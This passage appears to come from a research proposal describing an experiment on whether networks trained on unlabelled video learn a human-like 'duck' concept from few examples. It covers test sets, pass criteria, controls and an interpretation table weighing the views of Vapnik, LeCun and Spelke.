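Two networks of the same size would learn from this video without labels or captions. The plain network would be trained only to predict hidden parts of the video from visible parts. The designers of the primed network would build in some of the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. They would train it to treat parts that move together as one object, to represent objects as still existing when they are out of view, and to single out things that start moving by themselves.

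The researchers would then freeze both networks, extract a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder, and deposit a copy with an outside body. Nobody would look at what the features respond to until the copy was deposited. Otherwise, the researchers could keep adjusting the dictionary until it contained something they could call "flat bill".

For each network, a program and a bird expert would each choose ten predicates. The program would choose from the dictionary by a rule written in advance, using only the unlabelled video and the labelled examples. It might give priority to features that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained and that help to predict other features. The expert could also add new predicates by pointing to parts of the example pictures, such as the bill. Each of the four resulting learners would impose its predicates as approximate statistical invariants.

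**Teaching.** Each learner would get one, five or ten pictures labelled "duck" and the same number labelled "not a duck", with no coots, grebes or toys in either group. The ducks would belong to several species, so that the learner doesn't take "duck" to mean "mallard". Because the results could depend on which pictures are chosen, the researchers would repeat the teaching with 100 random sets of each size.

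**Testing.** The test pictures would separate ducks from things that usually accompany them or resemble them.

| Test pictures | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Coots | Whether any bird swimming on a pond counts as a duck |
| Grebes | Whether a swimming bird with a pointed bill counts as a duck |
| Rubber ducks | Whether shape is enough without feathers or life |
| Ducks on grass, in flight or asleep | Whether the learner needs water or a visible bill |
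| Pairs that differ in one attribute | Which attributes change the answer |

If a learner is right about 80% of the time, its score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points on 60 pictures and about 2.6 on 240, so each row should have at least 240 pictures. The pairs would follow the image edits of Klotz and colleagues, but people would check every edit. The pairs would cover eight attributes, including the shape of the bill, the feet, the plumage and the background.

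The researchers would compare the networks with people by asking at least 200 adults to judge the same pictures without telling them the correct answers. Many people call coots ducks, and a human-like learner should make that mistake about as often as they do. The adults would also decide whether a rubber duck counts as a duck. Because adults already know ducks, their answers can't show how fast people learn the category. The researchers would therefore repeat the experiment with a local bird that few people can name, such as the pipit, and teach it to people and networks from the same examples.

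A learner would pass if, after five examples, it met three conditions:

- Its error consistency with people, including on which birds it mistook for ducks, was at least 80% of the consistency between one person and another.
- Its ranking of the eight attributes by how often they changed its answer had a correlation of at least 0.8 with people's ranking. A random ranking would do this less than 2% of the time.
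- It gave the same answer to four harmless variants of a picture, such as a mirror image or a slightly different crop, about as often as people did, to within 5 percentage points.

Tests using odd-one-out judgments, invented properties or clips of a hen in a duck costume could supplement these conditions, but they should not decide whether a learner passes. Nobody yet knows how well people would agree on the costume clips, and odd-one-out choices mostly reflect broader distinctions.

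The test would have four controls. An untrained network would show how much of the performance comes from the design alone, which can be a lot, as it was for the larger network on the chicks' task. Groupings based on raw pixels would show whether colour and brightness are enough to pass. Ten randomly chosen features would show whether the choice of predicates matters. A network trained on the same video with labels for everything except ducks would show whether the test can be passed with this much video. The researchers would train every network from five sets of random starting weights, and a learner would have to pass with at least four of them.

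### What each result would mean

The researchers would publish the following table before training. The three positions are that useful predicates come from a teacher (Vapnik), from prediction on enough data (LeCun), or from structure that exists before learning (Spelke).

| Plain network, program chooses | Plain network, expert chooses | Primed network, program chooses | Primed network, expert chooses | Position favoured |
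|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Data |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Teacher |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Built-in structure |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Teacher or built-in structure, undecided |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | A combination of the two |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | None |

The result in the first row would be a clear counterexample to Vapnik's doubt that a machine can find good predicates. But if ten random features did equally well, the result would favour learning from data without supporting the idea that a few good predicates matter. The result also wouldn't settle whether infants have core knowledge, since they might have it even if a machine can do without it.

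The second row would support Vapnik most strongly if the expert had to add predicates that the dictionary lacked. If the expert only picked features already in it, then the network had found the predicates and the program had failed to select them. In that case, a better selection rule might succeed without a teacher.

A failure by the plain network would count against the data position only if more video had stopped improving its scores. To check this, the researchers would also train networks on a quarter and on half of the video. If scores were still rising steeply at the full amount, LeCun could reasonably reply that the network needed more experience. That reply would be weaker if scores had levelled off well below the threshold.

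Some results would be inconclusive regardless of what the table shows. If the untrained network or the pixel groupings passed, the test would be too easy. If the network trained with labels failed, the test might be too hard for any network of that size. If a learner passed with two sets of starting weights and failed with three, the outcome would depend too much on luck. If people hardly agreed about the coots and the rubber ducks, there would be no shared human concept for a network to match on those pictures.
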